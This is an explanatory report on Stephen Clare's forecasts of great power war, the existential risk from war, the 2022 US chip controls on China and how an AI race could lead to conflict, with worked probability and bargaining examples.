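# Stephen Clare on AI, US–China rivalry and the risk of great power war

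## How likely Clare thinks a great power war is

A great power is a state with global interests and the military strength to defend them. Such states fought the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars, but have fought no war on that scale since 1945. Scholars disagree about why, and so about how likely the peace is to last. Stephen Clare, who researches war and the international governance of artificial intelligence (AI), has tried to quantify that likelihood. He counts four great powers today: the United States, China, Russia and India.

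Clare has worked for the United Nations Development Programme and for Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropists. He worked with the philosopher William MacAskill on the book *What We Owe the Future* at the Forethought Foundation, and studied conflict risks and the geopolitics of AI at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI). He now oversees research processes and programs at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

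Clare's writing on the likelihood of war dates mostly from 2021 to 2023. It began with the *Great power conflict report*, a guide for donors that Founders Pledge published in November 2021. Three posts on the Effective Altruism Forum followed in 2022. In 2023 he wrote *Great power conflict*, a long profile of the problem for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Much of this work concerns existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or lasting damage to humanity's long-term prospects, and the rest deals with war itself. One of the 2022 posts models great power rivalry as an existential risk factor, something that raises the chance of several such catastrophes even if no war breaks out.

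### Two wars a century

Clare starts from the historical record. The political scientist Jack Levy identified ten "general wars" in the last 500 years, or two per century. In Levy's sense a general war involves at least two-thirds of the great powers and causes more than 1,000 battle deaths per million people. Two wars a century works out at a 2% chance each year. If the risk never changes, and one year's outcome has no effect on the next, the chance of at least one such war in the 77 years from 2023 to 2100 is

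1 − 0.98^77 ≈ 0.79

which Clare rounds to 80%. The same sum works backwards. The 77 years from 1945 to 2022 had about a 21% chance of passing without a general war. Luck of that order is too common to prove that anything changed after 1945, though it does count as some evidence.

Clare calls this a very simple model, and the count behind it is disputable. Levy compared seven studies of general wars, and their average is 1.5 wars per century, partly because one leaves out World War II. Clare thinks the difference hardly matters. At 1.5% a year, the chance of war by 2100 drops to 69%, and the chance of the long peace rises to 31%.

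### Constant risk or durable peace

Clare (2022), in *How likely is World War III?*, weighs two readings of the peace since 1945. On the constant-risk reading, the underlying danger hasn't changed and the world has been lucky. Clare takes the best case for this reading from the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, who wrote *Only the Dead*. Braumoeller counted the uses of force in which both sides fired, relative to the number of pairs of states that could plausibly fight, and looked for points where the rate shifted. By this measure, the Cold War was more violent than any period since 1800 except the world wars. The rate fell around 2000 to a level comparable with the late 1800s.

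Ben Garfinkel pointed out to Clare a flaw in Correlates of War, the dataset that Braumoeller relied on and that most researchers in the field use. For the years before 1920, it counts a country as a state only if it had diplomatic missions with Britain and France and more than 500,000 people. It therefore includes only 23 states in 1816, nearly all of them European, while another dataset includes 135. It also starts just after the Napoleonic Wars, when Europe was unusually quiet for decades. Both problems make the early nineteenth century look more peaceful than it was, which could hide a long decline in war.

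The psychologist Steven Pinker is the best-known defender of the other reading, durable peace, which is that the danger of great power war fell sharply after 1945. Clare finds some of the proposed causes of this fall more convincing than others.

- **Nuclear deterrence.** Most scholars agree that war between two nuclear-armed states is much less likely, although India and Pakistan fought a small one in 1999.
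- **Trade.** One set of estimates implies that the growth of US–China trade cut the chance of conflict between the two by 27%. Clare suspects the true effect is smaller, and notes that world trade stood at a record high just before World War I.
- **Democracy.** Democracies almost never fight each other, and the strength of the evidence surprised Clare. But the Soviet Union was not a democracy, and neither China nor Russia is one now, so this cannot explain why the great powers stayed at peace.

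He then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, to divide his confidence between the two readings. He tries to imagine how the arguments would look to someone who didn't know how long the peace had lasted, and starts with 65% for constant risk and 35% for durable peace. He also assumes that durable peace means an annual risk 80% lower, or 0.4%. The chance of 77 years without a great war is then 73% under durable peace and 21% under constant risk. Multiplying each starting confidence by the matching chance gives 0.14 for constant risk and 0.26 for durable peace. Rescaled to add up to one, these become 35% and 65%, the reverse of his starting figures.

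The chance of a war by 2100 is 79% under constant risk and 27% under durable peace, so those weights give a forecast of 45%. Clare also tried other starting points. Starting with 80% confidence in constant risk gives a forecast of 55%, and starting with 40% gives 35%.

Those bounds understate the uncertainty because they hold the assumed 80% drop fixed. The same calculation gives about 29% if durable peace cuts the annual risk by 95%, and about 65% if it only halves the risk. Great wars are too rare for the historical record to show which figure is right. Five members of Samotsvety Forecasting discussed Clare's post and put the chance of a direct great power conflict this century at 23.5%, partly because nuclear weapons have changed what leaders stand to lose.

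### Forecasts of different events

Clare's headline figures look similar from one publication to the next, but they belong to different events and different periods.

| Date and place | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021, Founders Pledge | War on the scale of World War II, or larger | Next 100 years | About 1 in 3 |
| 3 February 2022, first forum post | Serious, direct conflict of the world-war type | To 2100 | About 35% |
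| 15 February 2022, Clare | At least one major great power war | To 2100 | 45% |
| 2023, 80,000 Hours | War with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year and at least one of the four great powers on each side | Before 2050 | About 30%, or "one-in-three" |

The 2023 definition is far looser than Levy's, and a border war between China and India could meet it. Clare warns in a footnote that the 30% is not his forecast of World War III, which he thinks is much less likely. When the profile came out, he put the chance of that before 2050 at about 10%. Many people are more pessimistic. Cyprus Mail's *The polls predict war within five years, but that is not likely* (2026) reports a February poll in which 40% to 46% of respondents in the United States, Britain, France and Germany thought a world war likely within five years. The poll measures public worry and is of little use as a forecast.

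Under the looser definition, there have been two great power wars since 1945 if today's list of four great powers is applied to the past. American and Chinese soldiers fought each other in Korea until 1953, and China and India fought a border war in 1962. Clare acknowledges both wars, but doubts whether China and India were great powers in 1962. The long peace is good evidence about wars on the scale of 1914 or 1939, but much weaker evidence about the smaller wars that would also make the 2023 forecast come true.

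In the profile, Clare writes that if the risk is constant over time, his 45% estimate for 2100 implies 22% by 2050. The 2050 figure should be about 19%. A 45% chance over 77 years means an annual risk *r* for which (1 − *r*)^77 = 0.55, so *r* is about 0.77%. Over the 27 years to 2050, that gives a total risk of about 19%, which would reach 22% only around 2055.

The slip is small compared with the gap between either number and Clare's final estimate of 30%. A 30% chance by 2050 implies about 1.3% a year, or 64% by 2100 at the same rate. Part of the gap comes from the looser definition. The rest reflects Clare's view of current conditions, including worse US relations with China and Russia, the disputed border between China and India, and competition over AI.

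Clare also relied on Metaculus, a website that pools the predictions of many forecasters. In June 2023 its forecasts put the chance of a US–China war before 2035 at 17%, a China–India war before 2035 at 19%, and a US–Russia war before 2050 at 20%. If the three were independent, the chance of at least one would be 46%. They surely aren't, and forecasters on such sites may overrate dramatic events, but 30% does not seem alarmist by comparison for the event Clare defined. He calls anything from 10% to 50% reasonable for the coming decades.

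### How bad a war could get

Most wars stay small. Correlates of War lists 95 wars between states since 1816, and the median war caused 8,000 battle deaths. The average is 334,000 because a few wars were enormous. World War II alone caused almost 17 million battle deaths. Statisticians call this kind of distribution heavy-tailed.

Braumoeller fitted a power law to these deaths, in which the probability of a war of size *x* is proportional to *x*^−α. The smaller α is, the more likely very large wars are. In their 2022 post *How bad could a war get?*, Clare and Rani Martin found estimates of α for war deaths ranging from 1.35 to 1.74. Martin reviewed six papers and Braumoeller's book for the post. Any value below 2 gives the curve an infinite mean, so in practice the only limit on a war's size is the number of people alive.

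Under Braumoeller's fit, a war has a 1 in 200 chance of causing about 30 million battle deaths, roughly twice the toll of World War II. It has about a 1 in 3,300 chance of causing eight billion, which would be human extinction. The second war is some 270 times deadlier than the first and only about 17 times rarer. Since a new war has begun about every two years, Clare allows for 50 in the next century:

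1 − (1 − 1/3,300)^50 ≈ 1.5%

He thinks that is too high. A war that ended humanity would have to be over a hundred times the size of World War II. The logistics of a conventional war that large would be enormously complex, and leaders would have every reason to stop before killing everyone. But some corrections would raise the estimate, because the data include wars fought with cannons and horses and omit civilians, who die in large numbers in big wars.

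The statistics also give reason for doubt. Only two of the works Martin reviewed checked whether another curve fits as well as a power law. Both found one that does, and the study by Aaron Clauset and two colleagues found no reason to prefer the power law. Most of the alternatives have thinner tails, which make wars far larger than World War II much less likely. Clare and Martin also looked for a ceiling on the size of wars. Two political scientists had argued that public pressure and complexity limit how large wars can get. Clare and Martin were not fully convinced, and they saw no technological limit either, given nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and military AI.

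In February 2022, Clare put the risk of extinction from war by 2100 at just under 1%. He doubled Braumoeller's figure per war to allow for civilian deaths, and assumed that if peace proved durable, wars would be fewer and less likely to escalate. By 2023 he thought this estimate was too high and gave a range of 0.025% to 1% for this century. For the low end, he took the existential risk from nuclear weapons over the next 100 years as 0.01% and assigned half of it, 0.005%, to escalation through a major conflict. He assumed the same 0.005% each for biological weapons, AI, future weapons and conventional war, which brings the total to 0.025%, or one in 4,000.

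A war that left survivors could still do permanent damage, for instance if a dictatorship won and entrenched itself worldwide. Clare guesses that this risk is about as large as the risk of extinction, though he admits it is "really hard to say". He therefore doubles his range for extinction, which gives a 0.05% to 2% chance that war directly and seriously damages the long-term future this century. The top of that range is forty times the bottom, and the doubling adds another guess to an estimate already based on guesses. The estimate is best read as meaning that the risk is small but its size is very uncertain.

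### Grilo's objection

Vasco Grilo, another forum contributor, argued that even the bottom of such a range is far too high as a starting point. Grilo took the yearly deaths of combatants from 1816 to 2014, doubled them to allow for civilians, and divided them by world population. He kept the deadliest tenth of years, fitted 111 types of curve to them, and took the median forecast of the 100 that fitted best. This gave an annual chance of extinction of 6.36 × 10^−14, about one in 16 trillion. Clare's 2022 estimate works out at 0.0124% a year, roughly two billion times higher.

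Almost all of that gap comes from the choice of curve. Grilo's power-law fit to the same data gave 0.0122% a year, nearly identical to Clare's estimate. The generalised Pareto distribution, a more flexible relative of the power law, gave exactly zero. Across all the curves, the estimates ranged from zero to more than 1% a year, though the curves fitted the observed wars about equally well. The few curves with the highest estimates would dominate an average but barely affect the median. Another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, argued that something close to an average is right when we cannot tell which curve is true. Grilo answered that an average discards the information in the very low estimates. Clauset, who commented on a draft, thought that nobody should take such extrapolations as accurate.

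Clare conceded that his earlier estimates were "very likely" too high, perhaps by a factor of ten, and that he should have given more weight to curves other than the power law. But he thought Grilo's estimate was too low. He argued that World War II was so large partly because of new weapons and a more connected world, so past and future wars do not come from the same distribution. He also argued that each year can't be treated as a separate draw, because a major war lasts several years. His main objection was that someone who starts from a prior as extreme as one in 15 trillion, as he rounded it, needs an almost unimaginable amount of evidence to reach any ordinary level of concern. The world has more than 12,000 nuclear warheads and a nuclear-armed state is at war in Ukraine, so Clare did not believe that the present situation would end in extinction only once in 15 trillion years.

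Grilo replied that the number was a prior based only on past deaths, not a best guess about the world as it is. He added that any fundamental flaw in the method would probably affect Clare's estimate too, since both extrapolate from the same wars. That is a fair criticism of the top of Clare's range, which relies heavily on Braumoeller's curve, but it does not apply to the bottom, which Clare built from separate guesses about each weapon. At the bottom, they disagree about what the weapons can do. Grilo's own estimate of the risk of extinction from nuclear war, which does not rest on past death tolls, was 5.53 × 10^−10 a year. Clare's 0.005% a century for nuclear escalation is about 5 × 10^−7 a year, some 900 times higher, though it also covers unrecoverable collapse.

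## Rivalry as a danger in itself: Clare's 2022 model and the chip controls

Rivals begin building weapons long before a war starts, and those weapons partly determine how bad a great power war could get. Clare addressed this in his forum post of 3 February 2022, where he modelled rivalry as an existential risk factor. He warned readers that he had no academic background in international relations. To prepare, he had read several book-length literature reviews and spoken to about 20 experts.

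Clare describes three pathways:

- Tension between great powers makes other risks worse, even without a war.
- A war causes an existential catastrophe, through nuclear weapons or through weapons that do not exist yet.
- Humanity survives a war, but the winner imposes bad values permanently, or a second disaster strikes before the world has recovered.

### Tension without war

Clare uses "international tension" to mean a shared worry among states that conflict may be imminent. In his profile for 80,000 Hours, he imagines a "tension metre", a thermometer-like device that would peak in a world war. It would have read low for much of the nineteenth century after Napoleon, when the European powers mostly kept the peace, and again after the Soviet Union fell. It would have read high during the Cold War, although the United States and the Soviet Union never fought directly.

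Clare's main evidence comes from those decades. The world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to more than 64,000 in 1986. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but kept developing biological weapons, and accidental releases from its research facilities killed dozens of people. There were also nuclear close calls. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American reconnaissance pilot strayed into Soviet airspace near the North Pole. Soviet fighters took off to intercept the plane, and American fighters with nuclear weapons took off to protect it. The pilot turned back before the fighters met. Clare argues that leaders are quicker to read such accidents as hostile when tension is high.

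Clare thinks tension does harm in two ways. It makes cooperation harder, as when China left climate talks with the United States in 2022 in protest over Taiwan. It also speeds up the development of dangerous technology, because leaders who expect a war will take bigger risks to get ahead of a rival.

Clare gives some weight to the possible benefits of both effects. When tensions are high, states may invest more in defences, which could stop accidents as well as attacks. A divided world also tries a wider range of policies, so countries are less likely to all make the same mistake. He suggests that Covid-19 might have been even worse if every country had followed a policy like that of the United States. The Cold War record is also mixed, since the rivals still agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention.

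In 2022 Clare left the tension pathway out of his numerical model because he was too unsure of the net result of these effects. In 2023 he wrote that high tension makes the world "quite a bit more dangerous", but he still put no number on it. His case that rivalry is dangerous even without war therefore rests mainly on one historical example.

### Weapons that do not exist yet

Clare built the model in Guesstimate, a spreadsheet tool that works with ranges instead of single numbers. Its most important part covers future weapons, with one chain of steps for a century with a great power war and another for a century without one.

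| Step | Without a war | With a war |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of powerful new weapons | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| Deployment, if they exist | 5–30% | 30–70% |
| Existential catastrophe, if deployed | 0.1–15% | 0.5–25% |

He thinks invention is likely because the twentieth century produced several such technologies and the great powers are still paying for more. The United States, China and Russia together spent about $100 billion a year on defence research. The historian Ian Morris estimated, very roughly, that the West's capacity to make war grew fiftyfold between 1900 and 2000. Clare found it hard to imagine what could outdo a thermonuclear warhead, but a researcher in the 1930s would have had the same trouble foreseeing the atomic bomb.

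States seem unlikely to deploy a weapon this destructive in peacetime, since it would harm them too. But it could be released by accident, and a government that is losing a war may use a weapon it has barely tested. One commenter warned that a state might also build a world-ending weapon as a deterrent, and that the surest way to make the threat believable is to set up a system that really would carry it out.

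A worked example shows how the steps combine. The 35% chance of war is Clare's estimate from the same post, and the other figures are illustrative values from within his ranges:

With a war: 0.35 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.05 ≈ 0.5%

Without a war: 0.65 × 0.6 × 0.15 × 0.03 ≈ 0.2%

The total is about 0.7%, somewhat below the 1–2% that Clare reports for all pathways together. Replacing the illustrative figures for deployment and catastrophe with the midpoints of his ranges gives 1.9%. The total ranges from about 0.03% with every step at its lowest value to about 9% with every step at its highest. Most of that spread comes from the last step, the chance that a weapon nobody has invented would end civilisation if someone used it, for which there is no direct data.

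More than 99% of Clare's total comes from these future weapons. The other pathways he modelled often depend on one very unlikely step, or on several that are each somewhat unlikely. For a permanent dictatorship, he multiplied a 1% chance that a totalitarian state takes over the world after a war by a 1% chance that its rule never ends, to get 1 in 10,000. He put the risk from a second disaster after a war at about the same level. In the nuclear pathway, the two sides would have to use their nuclear weapons, and the exchange would then have to cause a severe nuclear winter, which he thought had perhaps a 5% chance of happening.

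Clare in one place describes the 1–2% as the risk "due to Great Power war", which is too narrow because the total includes catastrophes in a century without such a war. Those catastrophes make up a quarter of the risk in the worked example. Some of the weapons involved might also appear in a world without much rivalry, so the total doesn't measure how much danger better relations would remove.

Several of the academics Clare consulted "kind of hated" the model. They objected that it lacks feedback loops. New weapons can change the chance of war by raising or lowering tension, but the model treats that chance as fixed. The academics said it also omits rogue states and regional crises like the one in the Balkans that led to World War I. Clare acknowledged these omissions. The missing feedback may matter less than it seems, though. If new weapons raised the chance of war from 35% to 50%, the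 total in the worked example would rise from 0.7% to about 0.9%, a small change compared with the uncertainty about the last step.

Another objection changed Clare's mind on one point. He had argued that a war would leave humanity vulnerable only briefly, since Europe recovered within years of World War II. A commenter replied that if this century is unusually important, even a few decades of disorder could lead people to handle its biggest decisions badly. Clare admitted he had implicitly assumed that those decisions would come after civilisation had recovered, and called the assumption "pretty questionable". If they come sooner, his estimate for the post-war pathway is too low.

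### Whether military AI is an arms race

Clare thought AI's share of the risk was a key question. But in 2022 he did not think military AI development was an arms race, meaning a rapid, simultaneous increase in military spending and production by rival states. AI took up a small part of military budgets, which were stable and below 10% of GDP in all four great powers.

Clare relied for his spending figures on *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Scharre cited an estimate that the United States spent $5 billion on military AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget. He also used the scholar Michael Wallace's numerical test for an arms race. Military spending normally grows by 4% to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10%, and sometimes by as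 much as 25%.

Total spending in 2025 did not meet that test. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026) reports that American military spending fell by 7.5% to $954 billion, while China's rose by 7.4% to an estimated $336 billion. In October 2025 Scharre still put AI at barely 1% of the Pentagon's budget.

The Trump administration's request for fiscal year 2027 is much larger. The *Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the administration's new name for the Department of Defense, requests about 42% more money overall. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that the request includes $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control. That is about 4% of the $1.45 trillion total, but it isn't directly comparable with Scharre's 0.7% because the category covers more than AI.

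The most striking increase is for autonomous weapons. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group would get $54.6 billion, up from $225.9 million, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Part of the jump is bookkeeping, since a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings together all the department's unmanned programs. All but $1 billion of the money depends on reconciliation, a special procedure for passing budget bills.

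By November that money looked doubtful. Beinart's *Coons* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the subcommittee for defence spending, thought Congress had run out of time for reconciliation. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill would give the group an additional $3 billion, according to the committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. The draft would put defence at 3.22% of GDP, which the committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes as well below the Cold War average.

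Clare's judgement therefore still holds for spending, though by a smaller margin than in 2022. Granting the request in full would put American spending growth far above Wallace's threshold, but an arms race requires at least two countries, and China's latest increase is below the threshold.

Scharre's worry doesn't require an arms race in this sense. Commanders who merely believe they are in a race may field AI systems before anyone has tested them properly. He gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft whose developers, under schedule pressure, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a known aerodynamic hazard. That hazard later caused a crash that killed 19 American service members. Lawfare quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth making a similar trade-off for military AI, arguing that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" between AI systems and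 people. This is good evidence, at least of stated policy, for Clare's claim that rivalry can weaken safety standards.

### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking technology to China. Clare wrote a short forum post about it the following week. He drew on an analysis by Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, which identifies four chokepoints:

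- The best AI chips. Sellers need a licence, which officials will normally refuse, for chips that exceed two limits at once: 300 trillion operations a second, and 600 gigabytes a second in communication with other chips. The second limit singles out chips for large data centres and spares those in game consoles.
- The software that engineers use to design advanced chips. The three leading suppliers are all based in the United States.
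- The machines that make advanced chips. American citizens may no longer help to maintain them in China either.
- The components of those machines, without which China would have to build its own equipment industry almost from nothing.

Earlier controls had covered only military buyers and had worked badly. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to a Chinese military university, but the university kept getting them through shell companies. Because China deliberately blurs the line between civilian and military research, the Biden administration decided to block sales to all Chinese buyers.

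Clare asked how far the chip controls would set back Chinese AI, whether they would make war more or less likely, and how they would affect cooperation on other global risks. He did not take a position for or against them.

### The effect on Chinese AI

Clare could not tell whether the controls would delay Chinese AI by years or decades, and thought they might eventually push China to build a separate industry. One commenter guessed the delay would last a few years. Another pointed out that a Chinese language model trained entirely on Huawei chips was weak evidence of independence, because the Taiwanese company TSMC had made the chips and the new rules barred it from making more.

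Four years later, the best Chinese models are some months behind the leading public American ones, though the top American laboratories also have stronger unreleased models. A gap of decades has not opened up. But the comparison doesn't show what the controls would have done if Chinese companies had had no way around them. Those companies could rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad without importing any. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate in December 2026 that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with the company's chips, PBS News reported. Chinese developers also train models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. Reuters reported in November 2026 that one American official saw this as the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several.

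The United States has only just begun to close the route through foreign data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Unnamed sources cited by *The Business Times* say the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects that losing this access entirely would double the time between its major releases to a year or more. If so, American chips still matter a great deal to Chinese AI, and the policy has yet to have its full effect.

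This also bears on an objection from the comments that the United States was giving up leverage, because if China learned to do without American chips, Washington could no longer use them to bargain for safety standards. So far China has remained dependent on them. The objection may still prove right, because each tightening of the controls gives Chinese companies another reason to develop substitutes.

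### The effect on the risk of war

Clare thought the chip controls could either raise or lower the risk of war. Countries that trade less have less to lose from fighting, so cutting ties in critical industries could make war more likely, though he found the evidence on trade and peace surprisingly mixed. But some scholars think the most dangerous moment comes when one great power overtakes another. If so, holding China back might lower the risk by delaying that moment.

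The second effect is weaker. Delaying China's overtaking of the United States reduces the total risk only if the overtaking never happens or happens under better conditions. The theory behind this effect is also in dispute. A commenter on Clare's February post cited a footnote in *What We Owe the Future*, which mentions researchers who attribute the danger to the period of rough equality rather than the overtaking itself. On that view, slowing China down could make the dangerous period longer. It is also unclear how much chip controls affect the wider balance of power, given that China's military spending rose from about 30% of the American level in 2024 to about 35% in 2025, according to SIPRI's figures.

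Another commenter thought the controls would mainly affect China by showing that the United States saw AI as central to future power. That would confirm that the United States was in a race and encourage China to invest more. This is plausible, but China's leaders would have learned little from it, since Xi Jinping, according to CSIS, already believed that leadership in AI was critical to military and economic power.

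The absence of a war between the United States and China since 2022 is very weak evidence about how the controls affected the risk. The Metaculus forecast of a 17% chance of war before 2035 is equivalent to about 1.6% a year. At that rate, the chance of four years without war is 94%. If the controls had doubled the annual risk, it would still be 88%.

### The effect on cooperation

Clare's last question was whether confrontation over technology would make it harder to cooperate on climate change, pandemics and other shared problems. He did not think countries should always cooperate, because competing and trying different policies can make the world more robust. Climate talks broke down in 2022 over Taiwan, which shows that a quarrel in one area can damage work in another, but this happened before the October controls. The controls did not end contact over AI. Reuters reports that Chinese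 officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July 2026. It is much harder to say whether the two countries would have cooperated more without the controls, since their disputes over trade and Taiwan would have continued anyway.

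## How a race for AI could lead to war

The chip controls and the planned spending on autonomous weapons suggest that governments see AI as a source of national power. The current version of Clare's profile for 80,000 Hours argues that this could end in war, because leaders who expect a rival to gain a huge advantage from AI may decide to attack before the rival has it.

### How the profile changed

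AI was a much smaller part of the profile in 2023. Clare's summary from July of that year lists accidents, misunderstandings and failed negotiations as ways a war could start. It mentions AI mainly as a military technology that needs to be safer, and as a separate risk that people might do more good by working on. At the time, 80,000 Hours considered great power war less pressing than its highest priorities.

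The current version warns of "dangerous geopolitical upheaval" in its opening summary and has a section on a race for AI. 80,000 Hours now counts great power conflict among the top problems humanity will face as it develops advanced AI.

The AI passages probably date from 2025. A note to the new section calls Joe Biden a former president, so someone wrote or edited the note after January 2025. A copy under an older title, 80,000 Hours' *Great power war*, had AI passages by 23 December 2025. In June 2025 the organisation reorganised its priorities around the possible arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. Its announcement of the change, *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), doesn't name whoever revised the profile. Clare wrote and narrated the September 2023 audio version, but the AI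 argument may not be his, so the safest attribution is to the profile published under his name.

In the revised profile, the estimated chance of a great power war before 2050 is still about one in three, and the Metaculus figures still date from 2023. Nobody seems to have recalculated the estimate, so it doesn't measure how much AI adds to the danger.

### From a lead in AI to an attack

The argument starts with what a country could gain from leading in AI. If AI could do most of the jobs people do now, the leader's economy might grow at an unprecedented rate, and a larger economy can support a larger war effort. AI could also strengthen the armed forces directly by designing weapons, finding targets, analysing intelligence, managing supplies or replacing soldiers. A country could also use AI to spread its culture, or win allies by sharing the technology's benefits.

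The next step in the argument is that leaders may find a rival's lead intolerable. Leaders clearly take AI seriously. Xi Jinping said in 2018 that China must develop and control AI to secure its future in the next industrial revolution, and Donald Trump has said that the United States must "take the lead over China". But being willing to attack a rival goes much further than wanting to lead. The profile's main evidence of tension over AI is the American chip controls, which fall far short of an attack.

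A frightened government could then strike before its rival gains an advantage, or it could race to catch up and accept the risks. Racing would not necessarily cause a war, though it fits Clare's older claim that rivalry weakens safety standards. According to the same 80,000 Hours profile, neither outcome is inevitable, because countries could still find agreements that benefit them all.

### Why rivals may fail to strike a deal

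War is so destructive that both sides should normally prefer a negotiated settlement. To explain why they sometimes fight anyway, Clare uses five causes from the economist Chris Blattman's 2022 book *Why We Fight*:

- Unchecked interests: a leader may gain from a war while citizens and soldiers bear the costs.
- Intangible incentives: a war may promise revenge, honour or status.
- Uncertainty: states hide their strength or bluff, and a rival may decide to call the bluff.
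- Commitment problems: the side that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's bargain later.
- Misperceptions: leaders misjudge a rival's strength, beliefs or resolve, and demand too much.

Clare sees a commitment problem at the core of US–China relations. China's economy has been growing faster than America's, and Goldman Sachs projected in 2022 that it would be the larger of the two by 2040. A deal that looks fair to both countries today may look unfair to a stronger China later. The political scientist Graham Allison counted 16 historical cases in which one power threatened to displace another, and 12 of them ended in war. Clare notes that most other studies find a smaller effect, and that the result depends on how researchers define a power transition.

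Taiwan is the most obvious place for the rivalry to turn into war. The United States and China both value its location and technology industries. The United States also has democratic ideals and a reputation for defending allies at stake, while China's leaders see Taiwan's status as a matter of territorial integrity and past injustice. In June 2023, Metaculus forecasters gave a 68% chance that fighting between China and Taiwan would kill at least 100 people by 2050. That is four times their forecast for a US–China war, which covers only the years to 2035.

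AI complicates Clare's account. China's economic rise gives the United States a reason to act early, but the American lead in AI gives China one too. The two shifts could partly cancel out, but China's growth is gradual and would do little to offset a sudden American advantage.

### A worked example

The political scientist James Fearon set out the logic of commitment problems in a 1995 article, "Rationalist Explanations for War". A simple example along the same lines, with numbers invented for this report, shows why the size of the shift in power matters.

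Two states dispute a prize worth 100 in each of two periods. A war now would settle who holds it in both periods, and would cost each side 20. The declining state would win a war now with probability 0.7, so from fighting it expects

0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120

Suppose the declining state's chance of winning will fall to 0.1 in the second period. A war then would be worth 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10 to it, so it could not credibly threaten to fight, and its rival would have no reason to concede anything. The most it could get from peace is therefore the whole prize in the first period, worth 100, which is less than it would expect to get by fighting now.

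Both sides would prefer a peaceful split, with 130 for the declining state and 70 for its rival, to a war that gives them 120 and 40. But the declining state would have to receive at least 30 of its share in the second period, when its rival would be strong enough to refuse. The deal fails because the rival cannot credibly promise to hand over that 30.

If the declining state's chance of winning falls only to 0.6, its threat to fight is still worth 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 in the second period. It can then get up to 100 + 40 = 140 from peace, more than from war, so a bargain exists. The tipping point is 0.4, where the most it can get from peace is 120, the same as from war.

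Uncertainty makes war less attractive. Suppose the declining state doesn't know whether its chance of winning will fall to 0.1 or stay at 0.7. If it stays at 0.7, the threat to fight is worth 50 in the second period. The state prefers war now only if it thinks the fall to 0.1 is more than 60% likely.

The losses from war matter even more. If they exceed 40 for each side, fighting now is worth less than 100 to the declining state, so it prefers peace however far its chances will fall. A war over AI would therefore require leaders who are fairly sure that a large, sudden shift is coming and think the losses from war would be bearable.

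### Whether AI could overturn nuclear deterrence

The shift would be largest if AI gave one country a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines this as the ability to get its way across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney thinks a country that alone developed superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) would be more than 50% likely to gain such an advantage. One reader who had looked into the question put the chance below 10%. Other countries could no longer punish a country with this advantage for breaking its promises, so they might fight to stop it from gaining it.

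Nuclear weapons are the main reason for doubt. As long as each nuclear power can hit back after an attack, none sees an advantage in striking first. Strategists call this strategic stability. In 80,000 Hours' *AGI Won't End Mutually Assured Destruction (Probably)*, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani discuss how AI might threaten the ability to hit back. It might help an attacker locate and destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or greatly improve missile defence.

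Fearon himself thinks such a breakthrough is unlikely, as he argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the American research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test them together in advance. Even with an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 targets, an attacker would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all.

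Fearon suggests that the defender could respond by using decoys, isolating command systems from outside networks and sending orders using printed tables of random codes. Disabling command systems would work only for a time, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. A state could also get around missile defence by smuggling nuclear devices into its rival's territory or delivering them by sea. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defence.

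Fearon also doubts that faster economic growth would let one nuclear power dominate another. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. He compares conflicts between major powers before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tended to win, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A weaker side can therefore outbid a stronger one if it cares more.

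If this is right, a rival's lead in AI would not threaten a nuclear-armed state's survival, and a preventive war would do far more harm than it could prevent. But Fearon's argument is strongest when applied to the conquest of a nuclear-armed state and weaker for fights over other territory. He accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A one-sided lead in hacking could also give a country's conventional forces a large but temporary advantage. So AI could matter most in the dispute over Taiwan, which Clare considers the most likely to start a war.

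### Whether the shift would be sudden

Turning AI into military power takes time. Fearon argues that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, production lines and thousands of decisions by people who may disagree. If Chinese models stay only months behind American ones, China could catch up before the United States has turned its lead into weapons and trained units.

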